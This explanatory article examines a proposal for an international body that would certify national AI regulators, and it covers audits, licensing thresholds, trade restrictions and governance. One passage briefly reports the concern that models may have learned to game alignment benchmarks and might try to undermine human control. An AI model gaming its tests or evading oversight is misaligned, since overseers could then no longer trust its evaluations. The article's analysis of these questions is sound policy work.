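# Jurisdictional certification: an international body that certifies national AI regulators

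## What is jurisdictional certification, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Jurisdictional certification is a proposal for governing artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. An international body would audit each country's AI regulator and certify the country, rather than its companies, if its rules and regulator met an agreed standard. Certified countries would then restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones. No such body exists, but Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) worked the idea out in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI* and named the body the International AI Organization (IAIO).

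Suppose a company trains a large general-purpose model and sells it abroad. Its home country has a law requiring the company to test the model for dangerous abilities before release, and an agency to enforce that law. Auditors from the international body visit the agency and refuse to certify the country, because the agency employs nobody who can read the test results and has never punished a violation. Other countries then stop buying the model and any product with the model in its supply chain. They may also stop selling the country the specialised chips on which AI runs. The company loses its foreign customers even if it tested the model carefully, because the auditors were judging the regulator. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the longer report, Trager, Kreps and Harack give both weak law and weak enforcement as reasons for refusing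 a certificate.

Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports and publishes the results. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's oversight falls below ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States, even those that maintain their planes well. Jurisdictional certification is also modeled on two other bodies. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), also a UN agency, audits states' compliance with its shipping rules, and other countries' ports can detain or turn away the ships of states that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded, checks whether countries have working laws against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and publishes lists of those with weak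 ones.

### Why national rules might not be enough

A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it exactly and carry it off on an ordinary storage device. People anywhere can also use a model online. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more groups could use a stolen or freely published model than could have built one. Trager and colleagues add that someone could release an AI-designed pathogen far from where it was designed. A country with strict rules for its own developers would still be exposed to all of these risks. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) concluded in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even inside the nation that adopts it.

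International supply chains make AI products harder to regulate. A product on sale in one country may contain a model from a second, trained on chips from a third. A regulator at the point of sale sees only the finished product, and Trager and colleagues think such products may be nearly impossible for an agency to scrutinize if it cannot rely on the standards of its foreign counterparts. This argument supports certification more directly than the one about dangerous models leaking across borders, because an importing country would need some way of knowing whether the foreign regulator did its job.

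Countries may also race to weaken their rules. If a government expects lax regulation to give its companies an edge, it has a reason to loosen its rules, which puts pressure on other governments to follow. Domestic law can stop companies in the same country from cutting corners to compete, but nothing comparable restrains countries. Some pressures favor stricter rules. Companies under strict rules tend to lobby for equally strict rules abroad, which may be part of why American industry supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. AI companies also have reason to fear an accident at a careless rival, since Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged the whole nuclear industry, not only the operators at fault.

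In 2023 the race was largely a prediction. The best evidence since then comes from the European Union, whose AI Act was the most ambitious attempt at binding rules. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, attributes the change to worries about competitiveness, American tariff threats and lobbying by technology companies. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* likewise describes European regulators as increasingly afraid that aggressive rules would make Europe lose its place in a contest that American and Chinese companies dominate.

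That is competitive pressure on an actual law, but it falls short of a spiral. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. The postponed duties cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which are not the main concern of the 2023 proposal. The same amendment also banned systems that generate sexual content without the consent of the people shown.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes that a country gains anything by removing its safety rules. Abiri argues that leads in AI do not last, citing the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If Abiri is right, governments that race are making a mistake, and in principle someone could persuade them to stop without an international body. But Abiri says the mistake persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability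 and politicians prefer simple stories. A trade penalty might change those motives where argument does not, because it would give exporters a commercial reason to want a credible regulator at home.

States have yet to agree on international rules for AI, despite the case for them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework within a year and to set up independent oversight. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that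 earned trust because governments held their makers to account. As Xinhua reports the two speeches, he did not explain how such oversight would work.

Jurisdictional certification is one answer, and it would require countries to share fairly few rules. Europe, the United States and China disagree about privacy, for example, and Trager and colleagues do not expect them to stop. The certificate would cover only minimum standards, which every certified country must adopt and enforce. Trager and colleagues would start with threats to public safety from frontier AI because they think states' interests overlap most there.

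### Who checks whom

The proposal repeatedly uses four terms that are often confused. Licensing requires a company to get an authority's permission before it trains or releases a model. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an audit as a process of gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements set in advance. An audit may lead to certification, which ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, describes as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body itself works to international standards.

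A small version of this arrangement already exists for AI companies. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation should manage AI, but ISO does not certify organisations itself. Britain's accreditation service, UKAS, has accredited the certification body BSI to audit organisations against the standard and issue certificates. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft all hold certificates to the standard from BSI or another certification body. A researcher at the think tank CEPA points out that these certificates guarantee little. An auditor has confirmed that the company has a process for identifying and managing risks, but people may still be able to misuse its model.

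Those certificates all go to companies, whereas jurisdictional certification would certify a country, and each company would deal only with its own regulator. In ISO's terms, the IAIO would resemble an accreditation body, since its main job would be to oversee regulators. The word "certification" is still defensible, because the IAIO would judge the country's statutes as well as its agency.

The obvious alternative is a supranational licensor, an international body that would grant or refuse developers permission to build or release AI. It would oversee developers directly rather than through national regulators.

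| | Jurisdictional certification | Supranational licensor |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of oversight | certifier → national regulator → developer | licensor → developer |
| What the international body examines | a country's laws and its regulator | the developer and its models |
| Who permits or refuses a model | the national regulator | the international body |
| Who suffers when the finding is bad | every AI exporter in the country | the developer concerned |

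Because national regulators oversee developers, inspectors from the International AI Organization (IAIO), the proposed certifying body, are kept away from developers' trade secrets, at least in countries that run their own regulator. The IAIO could monitor companies directly for states that lack the means and ask for help. Where a national regulator does the monitoring, the IAIO learns about a dangerous model through that regulator rather than directly.

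### The institutions under debate in 2023

Debate over what sort of international body AI needs, if any, predates the 2023 proposal. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compared a single central institution with a patchwork of institutions and found serious problems with centralisation. Central institutions are slow to build, as with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. Central institutions can also be brittle once built, and they face a choice between strict rules, which keep states out, and wide membership, which weakens the rules.

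Trager and colleagues have partial replies. Negotiating speed varies a great deal. In 1944, for example, 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in about a month. On breadth and depth, they propose that a small group of states begin and use access to their markets to draw in the others. Whether that avoids the dilemma depends on how much those markets matter to the states outside the group.

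By the summer of 2023 the debate had settled on a handful of existing organisations as models.

- **An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).** One international body would monitor and inspect AI activity everywhere and refer violations to the UN Security Council, an idea that OpenAI's leaders put forward in May 2023. Trager and colleagues object that the Security Council is slow and politicised.
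- **A scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).** It would assemble what experts know about the risks and try to build a consensus, without making or enforcing rules.
- **A joint laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre.** States would pool money and researchers to work on AI safety, or on advanced AI itself, so that fewer competitors had reason to take risks.
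- **A club of aligned states.** A few like-minded countries would set standards among themselves, which is quicker and makes it easier to share secrets, but leaves everyone else with less reason to regard the standards as legitimate.

These models overlap. A panel or laboratory could supply the evidence for a certifier's standards, and a certification scheme that started with a few states would be a club until others joined. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars still draw on the IAEA, ICAO, the IPCC and CERN, and that several proposals combine features from more than one.

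### Who wrote the report, and why it stops at civilian AI

The central mechanism was published a month before the full proposal. In July 2023, Ho and colleagues surveyed possible institutions and listed ways to persuade states to take part in a governance organisation. One option, which they described in a single sentence, was for states to restrict imports of AI from countries the organisation had not certified, much as they keep out flights from places without ICAO's approval. Three of them, Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie, were among the twelve people who wrote the August report, which is built around this idea.

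Trager, of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and the Centre for the Governance of AI, led the August report with Ben Harack of Oxford and Anka Reuel of Stanford. Most of the other authors came from universities and research institutes, but two, Owen Larter and Simon Staffell, worked for Microsoft. Although a note says the report does not necessarily represent the views of the authors' employers, Microsoft had an interest in the subject. The report explains that large AI companies might welcome harmonised rules because they would no longer have to tailor products to each country and their competitors would face the same burdens. Microsoft's interest does not make the argument wrong, but it suggests some caution about the claim that everyone benefits, since a company that sells worldwide stands to gain more from uniform rules than one that sells only at home.

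The proposal covers civilian AI only. Trager and colleagues count every system as civilian unless a state directly controls its development and wants it for sensitive work, such as defence or spying. They chose this scope mainly because industry led AI development, so they expected serious dangers to appear in the private sector first. Companies produced the overwhelming majority of leading models in 2022, when American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government invested $3 billion. They also thought civilian regulation was feasible, because China, the European Union, the United States and Britain were all discussing domestic rules and other industries had international arrangements to copy. They did not want civilian rules to wait for arms control, which is slow and often fails. In November 2026, Guterres was still urging states to open negotiations on a binding agreement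 about lethal autonomous weapons.

The boundary between civilian and military AI is less firm than the definition suggests. Guterres told the Security Council in the same speech that the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring, and the 2023 report is inconsistent about where to draw it. Its definition depends on who built the system and for what purpose, while its introduction says the distinction depends on how people apply the technology. A commercial model that an army later adopts is therefore civilian under the definition but military under the introduction. The definition is more useful for a certifier, because the national regulator would have examined such a model before any army bought it. A model that a government builds for its own armed forces falls outside the scheme either way. The authors hope for some indirect influence even there, since military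 technology mostly depends on civilian technology and supply chains.

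## How would an international body certify a country?

Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI countries would already be regulating their own developers by the time the IAIO opened. They expect those regulators to help other governments set up similar agencies by lending experts and sharing whatever technical information they safely can. A group of like-minded states would then found the IAIO. The process could start at a global summit, followed by six months to agree on how the organisation would work, though the standards could take longer.

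From then on the procedure would repeat:

1. The IAIO drafts minimum standards together with national regulators, companies and academics.
2. Each state that wants a certificate writes the standards into its own law and makes some authority responsible for enforcing them.
3. The IAIO audits the state's laws and its regulator.
4. It certifies the state or refuses.
5. It revises the standards as the technology changes, and audits the state again.

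Companies take part in the first step because a few of them employ most of the people with the necessary technical knowledge. ICAO draws on industry through expert panels for the same reason. Their involvement also gives companies a chance to write weak rules for themselves, and Trager and colleagues regard industry capture as a constant risk for any standards body.

In the second step, states would have some freedom to choose the means. A country could create a single AI agency or divide the work among existing agencies. Trager and colleagues suspect that a single agency would work better, but they would not require one.

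The last step, in which a state must keep complying to keep its certificate, is the vaguest. The design doesn't specify how often audits would happen or what would trigger an early one. ICAO can send a state a mandatory request for information about its oversight system. The IAIO would probably need a similar power, since an AI regulator could fall badly behind its industry in a year.

### What the auditors would test

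To be certified, a country would have to have adopted the international standards in statute and be able to enforce them reliably. Trager and colleagues think the assessment would probably also cover whether the regulatory system achieves a defined set of outcomes. They take this idea from FATF, which rates countries on eleven outcomes.

A country's statute is easy to assess, because a lawyer can compare its text with the international standard. The regulator's capacity to enforce the statute is harder to judge. Auditors would presumably look at the agency's budget, legal powers and staff skills, although Trager and colleagues list no indicators. An agency can have enough money, power and skill and still never punish anyone, which is the best reason for checking results as well.

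The most important result to judge a regulator by is the absence of a disaster, but a few quiet years reveal little about whether it did its job. Auditors also can't simply measure how dangerous a country's models are. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests. Auditors could more easily measure things such as the share of large training runs that had a licence, or how long a regulator took to act on a violation. Those numbers would show whether the regulator was diligent, but not whether the models were safe.

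Trager and colleagues also set no pass mark. They write that the IAIO would certify states that achieve and maintain "full compliance", but they don't explain how to score it. Taken literally, the phrase means that a country would lose its certificate over one missing provision. It is also hard to reconcile with states' freedom to choose how they meet the standards. If two countries enforce the same rule through quite different arrangements, an auditor has to use judgement rather than a checklist to decide whether the arrangements are equivalent.

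### Three licences and a liability rule

Trager and colleagues sketch one standard that the IAIO could adopt. Every certified country would have to license frontier models, the firms that train them and the data centres where they train them. Trager and colleagues give example figures for two of the licensing thresholds. The threshold for models is based on the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of computer arithmetic, used in training. This total is a common measure of a model's scale.

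| Licence | Example threshold | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and deploying a frontier model | more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Before training, the firm gives the regulator details of the training procedure, the data and the hardware. The firm or a third party assesses the risks. The regulator checks that the run took place on the declared hardware and controls access to the finished model. |
| Operating as an AI firm | training above some amount of compute (no figure) | The firm demonstrates that its systems are secure, follows guidance on sharing models and documents its past compliance. |
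| Running a data centre | more than 1,000 data-centre-grade chips | The operator refuses computing power to unlicensed firms and projects, accounts for every such chip it buys from manufacturers, protects frontier models against attack, and reports customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes. |

The regulator would continue to control access to a model after its release. It would require security measures against forbidden kinds of fine-tuning (further training that changes how a model behaves), forbidden kinds of systematic querying, and unauthorised copying of the model's code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

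The data-centre licence makes the other two easier to enforce. A firm that ignores the rules still needs somewhere to train, and an operator that rents chips to it risks penalties and the loss of its own licence. This works less well when the developer owns the data centre, because the company must then report its own training run.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the capabilities of frontier models can be unpredictable, so a risk assessment before training is a forecast, and the regulator would need to assess the model again once it was finished. The early filing would still be useful because it would cover models that a company trains but does not release, which a rule that applied only at release would miss. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes three such models at Anthropic, from August, September and November 2026. The company had released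 none of them by early December.

Alongside the licences, Trager and colleagues want national legislators to make developers liable for harm. In the United States, someone hurt by an AI system can sue under tort law, and the Federal Trade Commission can act under consumer protection law. Both routes have gaps, and victims of many possible harms might struggle to establish that they have the right to sue. New laws would therefore penalise firms that break the standards for responsible development and release. It is unclear whether a country without such laws could still get a certificate. Trager and colleagues also do not say whether a victim in one country could sue a developer in another. This is a notable gap, since the scheme exists because harm crosses borders.

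### How the thresholds have aged

The example of 10²⁴ FLOP was already low in August 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly twenty times as much. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five hundred times the example.

Many models would therefore need a licence. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number above 10²³ at 324 or more, so the 10²⁴ threshold would have covered between a few dozen and a few hundred. The count is rising quickly, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. According to Epoch AI, regulators who use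 compute thresholds will have to either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

Raising the compute threshold has become riskier, though. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them far less. 机器之心 reports that these included models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the American AI Diffusion Framework used to select models for control, would have missed most of that year's Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, developers evidently get much more out of each operation than they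 did in 2023. Trager and colleagues anticipated this, writing that the IAIO would have to adjust the threshold for algorithmic efficiency.

Outsiders are poorly placed to do the adjusting because leading companies do not publish their training compute. Bachler (2026) notes in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that independent estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Epoch AI had tentatively estimated that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. Licensing would help because the regulator would see a firm's actual plans before training began.

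Other proposals set very different compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which give figures. Proposals led by Miotti and by Aguirre would license or monitor training above 10²⁵ FLOP and ban it above 10²⁷. A much stricter one, led by Scher, would start licensing or monitoring at 10²² and ban training above 10²⁴, the level at which the IAIO's sample standard would first require a developer to have a licence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats 10²⁴ as a threshold below the frontier, which is the most cautious choice but may burden regulators and companies for no benefit.

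That burden depends on what crossing the threshold requires. Telling the regulator about a training run takes a company little effort, so 10²⁴ still makes sense as a threshold for notification. It makes less sense as a threshold for risk assessment, hardware checks and access controls together, because few regulators could carry out all three properly for hundreds of models. The IAIO could set a low threshold for notification and a higher one for the full licence, but the sample standard has only one.

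A single figure for training compute also doesn't cover changes to an existing model that take little compute. Trager and colleagues recognise that a system built on top of a large model can have very different capabilities and also needs regulation, but their sample covers such systems only through the controls on access. Scher's proposal sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which is any work on a model after its first, general stage of training.

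Another option is to measure the model itself. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. This loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and it would reflect efficiency gains that a FLOP count misses. But Kaplan points out that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so a threshold on loss alone would not capture whatever that stage adds.

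The data-centre threshold has the opposite problem, since a fixed number of chips does more work as chips get faster. The H100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip in 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training runs typically achieve less than this maximum, but at 40 percent of it, a thousand H100s would complete 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. An operator with 999 of them could therefore host a licensable training run every month without needing a licence itself. The developer would still need one, but the operator would have no duty to report the run.

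A run on the scale of GPT-4 would occupy the same thousand chips for about twenty months. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of late 2025 could finish more than twenty such runs in one month. A threshold of 1,000 chips is therefore far below the size of the facilities where companies train their largest models, but it is not low enough to cover every site that could train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP.

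Trager and colleagues suggest that total operations per second might be a better measure than the number of chips. They also want regulators to consider how close together the chips are and how fast their connections are, so that nobody can avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster into small ones. If a developer spreads a single run over several providers, the reports that licensed operators file on their customers could help regulators spot it.

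### Help for states that lack a regulator

A small country could pass all these laws and still have nobody able to apply them. If it asked the IAIO to monitor its companies, IAIO staff would do the technical work and the state would impose any penalties. The state would save the cost of building an agency and keeping it up to date. Because the IAIO would apply similar standards everywhere, other countries would also have some assurance that local firms were not getting lenient treatment. Hans Blix made a similar point when he led the IAEA, comparing its inspections to a lift company's and observing that people might trust a sign less if it said the building's owner had inspected the lift.

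Some countries might use the service only temporarily. A government that wants its companies to export soon could hand monitoring to the IAIO while it builds its own agency. The IAIO would help build that agency by sending experts and finding partner countries to assist. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, for example, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

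The same organisation would then be monitoring a country's companies and judging whether the country monitors them adequately. Trager and colleagues assign the two jobs to separate organs within the IAIO, and say that certifying such countries might cost less. Any saving would come partly from having auditors check their own colleagues' work. The auditors could reasonably concentrate on whether the state punishes the violations that IAIO staff find, but someone else would need to check the monitoring.

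The IAIO could also keep a register of who owns AI chips and where they are. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register that gives every chip a unique identifier, and compare it to the IAEA's tracking of nuclear material. The register is optional, but it would give auditors evidence that does not come from the regulator under audit. If a country's buyers had taken delivery of 50,000 chips and its licensed data centres declared only 30,000, auditors could ask the regulator to account for the other 20,000. The IAIO would also collect information about emerging risks and pass it on to national regulators.

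Trager and colleagues do not say who would pay for certification. They expect developing countries to take part at low cost, which implies that richer states or companies would cover much of the expense. Fees from companies would raise questions about the body's independence. If a few rich states paid, they could threaten to stop when an audit went against them.

### Who would run the IAIO

The IAIO could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit organisation or a public-private partnership. A UN agency, like ICAO, would have the strongest claim to speak for all states. But the five permanent members of the Security Council have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear energy. All five have nuclear weapons and want to stop other states from getting them, which makes the IAEA easier to run. In AI, some of them are direct rivals and might see the IAIO as a way to learn about each other's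 companies.

A non-profit could avoid some of these quarrels and probably move faster. The usual example is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private body that manages the internet's domain name system. It has done this effectively, but governments that want more influence over its decisions complain that it lacks legitimate oversight. Public-private partnerships fall in between. Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria both have governments, companies and charities on their boards. Trager and colleagues say the choice is unclear in their main discussion, but their summary of the regime lists the IAIO as an independent non-profit.

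The founders would not need a treaty, because a certificate is only a finding and the states that act on it do so under their own trade laws. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) lists the lack of need for a treaty among the scheme's advantages. But a treaty could commit governments to admitting the IAIO's auditors and paying regular dues. Without one, the IAIO would depend on each state's continuing interest in being certified.

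Trager and colleagues suggest the IAEA's board as a model. The outgoing board reserves ten seats for the countries it judges most advanced in nuclear technology. An IAIO board set up the same way would reserve seats for the leading AI states, and the list would change as other countries caught up. Without reserved seats, powerful states might not join. Weighted votes, permanent seats or a consensus rule, which in practice favours the powerful, could also encourage them to join.

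Countries without advanced AI would also need a real say, because the rules would affect them. Trager and colleagues want seats for these countries, for technical experts and for civil society groups. They cite the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides its general assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, making it harder for industry to dominate.

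The plan for the staff is less convincing. Trager and colleagues suggest that the board could elect the staff of each organ for limited terms, with regional quotas. But they also stress the value of a permanent secretariat that is independent of the members. Auditors who need board members' votes to keep their jobs are not very independent of them, especially when auditing a country that has a seat on the board.

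### Two countries apply

Arden and Belmar are two hypothetical countries. Arden has four frontier developers, dozens of large data centres and its own AI agency. Belmar has one data centre, whose 3,000 chips mostly serve foreign customers, and one company that hopes to train a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Few real countries resemble Arden. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries.

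Arden's regulators and companies help draft the standard. The country's existing law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so its parliament lowers the threshold to 10²⁴ and adds a licence for data centres. The IAIO's auditors compare the new law with the standard and find nothing missing. They then choose twenty recent training runs and ask the agency for its records on each. Seventeen of the records are complete, but for the other three runs the agency never checked which hardware the developer used. The auditors also learn that two data-centre operators failed to report customers who were training frontier models, and that the agency knew and did nothing.

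Arden fails on a strict reading of "full compliance". An auditor might prefer to certify it on condition that it fixes the problems within a year, but the 2023 design doesn't allow this. Arden disputes the result, but the design has no appeals procedure. Arden can complain to the board, where it holds one of the reserved seats, and the design doesn't prevent it from voting on its own case. The agency eventually fines the two operators, completes its records and passes a second audit.

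Some years later, a new government halves the agency's staff. The IAIO has to decide whether to withdraw the certificate immediately or issue a warning and give Arden time to restore the agency. Immediate withdrawal would cut off Arden's exporters and disrupt foreign customers who rely on their models. A long grace period would leave other countries trading with a state whose regulator no longer works. Trager and colleagues do not describe a procedure for withdrawing certificates, so the IAIO would have to invent one, possibly during a dispute with one of its most powerful members.

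Belmar instead copies the licensing rules into law, gives a ministry the power to fine companies and revoke licences, and asks the IAIO to do the monitoring. The local company sends its training plans to IAIO staff, who examine them and advise the ministry to grant the licence. At the data centre, the same staff find that an unlicensed foreign firm has rented 2,000 chips for two months.

The IAIO cannot fine anyone in Belmar, so it reports the violation to the ministry. Trager and colleagues say that a state in this position complies fully only if the IAIO's monitoring is credibly linked to the state's own penalties, so that companies' failures get a timely response. If the ministry fines the operator, Belmar should get its certificate. If the ministry spares the operator to protect the country's only data centre, the IAIO should refuse, even though its own monitoring worked. The decision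 is harder if IAIO staff overlook the foreign firm altogether. Belmar has no experts who could notice the mistake, and the auditors would have to decide whether to fail a country for their own organisation's error.

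## How would trade restrictions enforce certification?

Suppose the IAIO refuses Belmar a certificate. It can't fine Belmar or close its data centre, so any pressure has to come from other governments. Trager and colleagues propose that certified states write two restrictions into their own trade laws. The first would ban imports of goods and services whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. The second would ban exports to that country of chips, models and other inputs for building AI.

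Under the import rule, Belmar's AI company would lose its foreign customers almost at once. The export rule would take longer to have an effect, because the 3,000 chips already in Belmar's data centre would keep working until the operator needed to replace them. But it would also affect a country that builds AI only for its own use and so has no exports to lose. The export rule would work only if the few countries that make advanced chips were among the certified states.

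Trager and colleagues describe certification as necessary for chip exports but probably not sufficient, since governments already restrict chip sales for other reasons. That weakens a geopolitical rival's incentive to get certified. If its government expects Washington to withhold chips whatever its regulator does, the import rule is the only trade restriction pushing it to seek certification.

The export rule has precedents in four groups of supplier states, which coordinate controls on technology for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological, and conventional weapons. Some of the controlled items, such as common chemicals and laboratory equipment, have many innocent uses. Members exchange information about sensitive sales and follow a "no undercut" policy, so that a buyer whom one member has refused can't simply go to another.

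### What officials and companies would have to trace

Trager and colleagues word the import rule in several ways. The narrowest version covers "relevant AI products", and a broader one covers any goods with uncertified AI in their supply chain. The broadest requires that any AI involved in developing a product come from a certified country. Under that version, Arden would have to refuse to import a chair if its designer had used Belmar's model to improve the drawings.

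The Montreal Protocol's negotiators faced a similar choice over how far to follow a substance through a supply chain. UNEP's *Article 4*, the Protocol's original text on trade with countries outside the treaty, required each party to ban imports of ozone-depleting substances from those countries. It also required the parties to list products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators, so that they could ban those too. A later paragraph gave the parties until January 1994 to decide whether it was feasible to restrict goods made with the substances but no longer containing any, such as a circuit board cleaned with a banned solvent. In 1993 they decided it was not. The chair is the same kind of case, and an inspector would find even less evidence in it than in the circuit board.

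Trade restrictions are easier to enforce on products with a model inside them, but it is still hard. A customs officer at Arden's port can't tell by looking at a hospital scanner that its software is built on Belmar's model. The importer would have to ask the manufacturer where the model came from and declare it, and the manufacturer would have to ask its software supplier. Timber certification handles this by requiring every business that takes ownership of the wood to hold a certificate. Trager and colleagues note that such a chain of custody is most useful when certified and uncertified goods look alike, and that techniques exist for marking digital files and detecting changes to them. But an ordinary digital fingerprint identifies one exact file, so it no longer matches if the supplier trains the model a little further.

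Many AI products never pass through customs. An app can send each request to a server abroad, and its developer can switch the server to a different model without changing the app. An app store could demand a declaration and remove developers who lie, but inspecting the app itself would reveal little. A cloud provider knows more about the models it sells under its own name than about the files its customers upload. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products, and expect that export-control systems would have to keep evolving.

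The licences in the sample standard would make trade restrictions easier to enforce. Every frontier model trained in a certified country would have one, so a seller could cite the licence and an importing regulator could look it up. Officials could then check for a valid licence instead of having to prove that a model came from Belmar. This wouldn't cover models too small to need a licence, or copies that users conceal.

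Chips are easier to track than software because they are physical objects made by a few manufacturers. But a Belmar company could rent a thousand chips in Arden over the internet without any of them crossing a border. An export rule that applied only to shipments would not cover this, so Arden's data-centre operators would have to check where their customers come from, as well as whether those customers hold a licence.

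### A choice or a duty to restrict trade

This account calls the rule weak if each certified state chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified ones, and strong if a state must restrict that trade to be certified. The full 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues treats the strong rule as an option, to be introduced after some lead time. Their short summary goes further by making a commitment to the import ban one of the certification standards, and a commitment to the export ban a possible second.

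The weak rule has a free-rider problem. If Arden stops buying from Belmar, Arden's businesses lose a supplier, but every country benefits if Belmar improves its regulator. Each government would therefore prefer that others punish Belmar. International agreements are often poorly enforced for this reason.

The strong rule makes enforcement the default. The restriction would already be in Arden's statutes, and Arden would risk losing its own certificate if it made an exception for Belmar. To relax the restriction without that risk, Arden would have to persuade other states to change the international standard. Trager and colleagues say that this reverses the usual logic "to some extent", because states have to act together to avoid enforcement.

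Someone at the IAIO must still notice that Arden is trading with Belmar and be willing to withdraw Arden's certificate. If Arden is a large market with a reserved seat on the board, withdrawing its certificate takes about as much political courage as punishing Belmar would have. The strong rule therefore moves part of the free-rider problem from trade ministries to the certifier. It probably works best against small and medium-sized states, which the board can offend without serious consequences.

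The Montreal Protocol is one of two existing agreements that resemble the strong rule. It required its parties to ban imports of the chemicals it controlled from countries that had not joined. Brack, in a chapter on the Protocol's trade provisions, explains that such a country could escape the restrictions if it submitted data and the parties found that it complied anyway. The restrictions therefore depended on what a country did about the chemicals as well as on whether it had joined.

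The other is the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to keep diamonds that finance rebel wars out of legal trade. According to the Kimberley Process, it has 60 participants representing 86 states, with the EU counted as one participant. Hong Kong's entry in the World Trade Organization (WTO) database of trade restrictions, *Hong Kong, China #5126 (v.7)* (2025), describes a ban on rough diamonds from non-participants that took effect in January 2003. A companion entry, *Hong Kong, China #5105 (v.7)* (2025), covers exports to non-participants. States can evidently maintain a mandatory ban like this for two decades. But rough diamonds are physical goods that travel with a paper certificate, and the trade is small enough for Hong Kong to register the dealers.

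The Kimberley Process has also struggled to act against a powerful participant. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it objected to any discussion of what the war meant for the diamond trade. In November 2024, the EU's diplomatic service complained in its statement *Kimberley Process* (2024) that the scheme had failed to address the matter for a third year running. By then, the EU and the G7 had imposed their own bans on Russian diamonds. Russia kept its place in the scheme, and the states that wanted to punish it had to do so separately, which the strong rule is supposed to make unnecessary.

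### When joining pays

Trager and colleagues warn that the strong rule is harder to launch, because the founders need more political will. It may also be brittle, since the departure of a key state or a few important markets could set off a cascade in which the agreement fell back to the weak rule or collapsed. They don't model this, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

The numbers in this example are invented. A state has AI trade worth 10 with the rest of the world, and meeting the international standard would cost it 2. States that are already certified account for a share *s* of its trade. The example assumes that they all restrict trade with uncertified states, even where the weak rule leaves them a choice.

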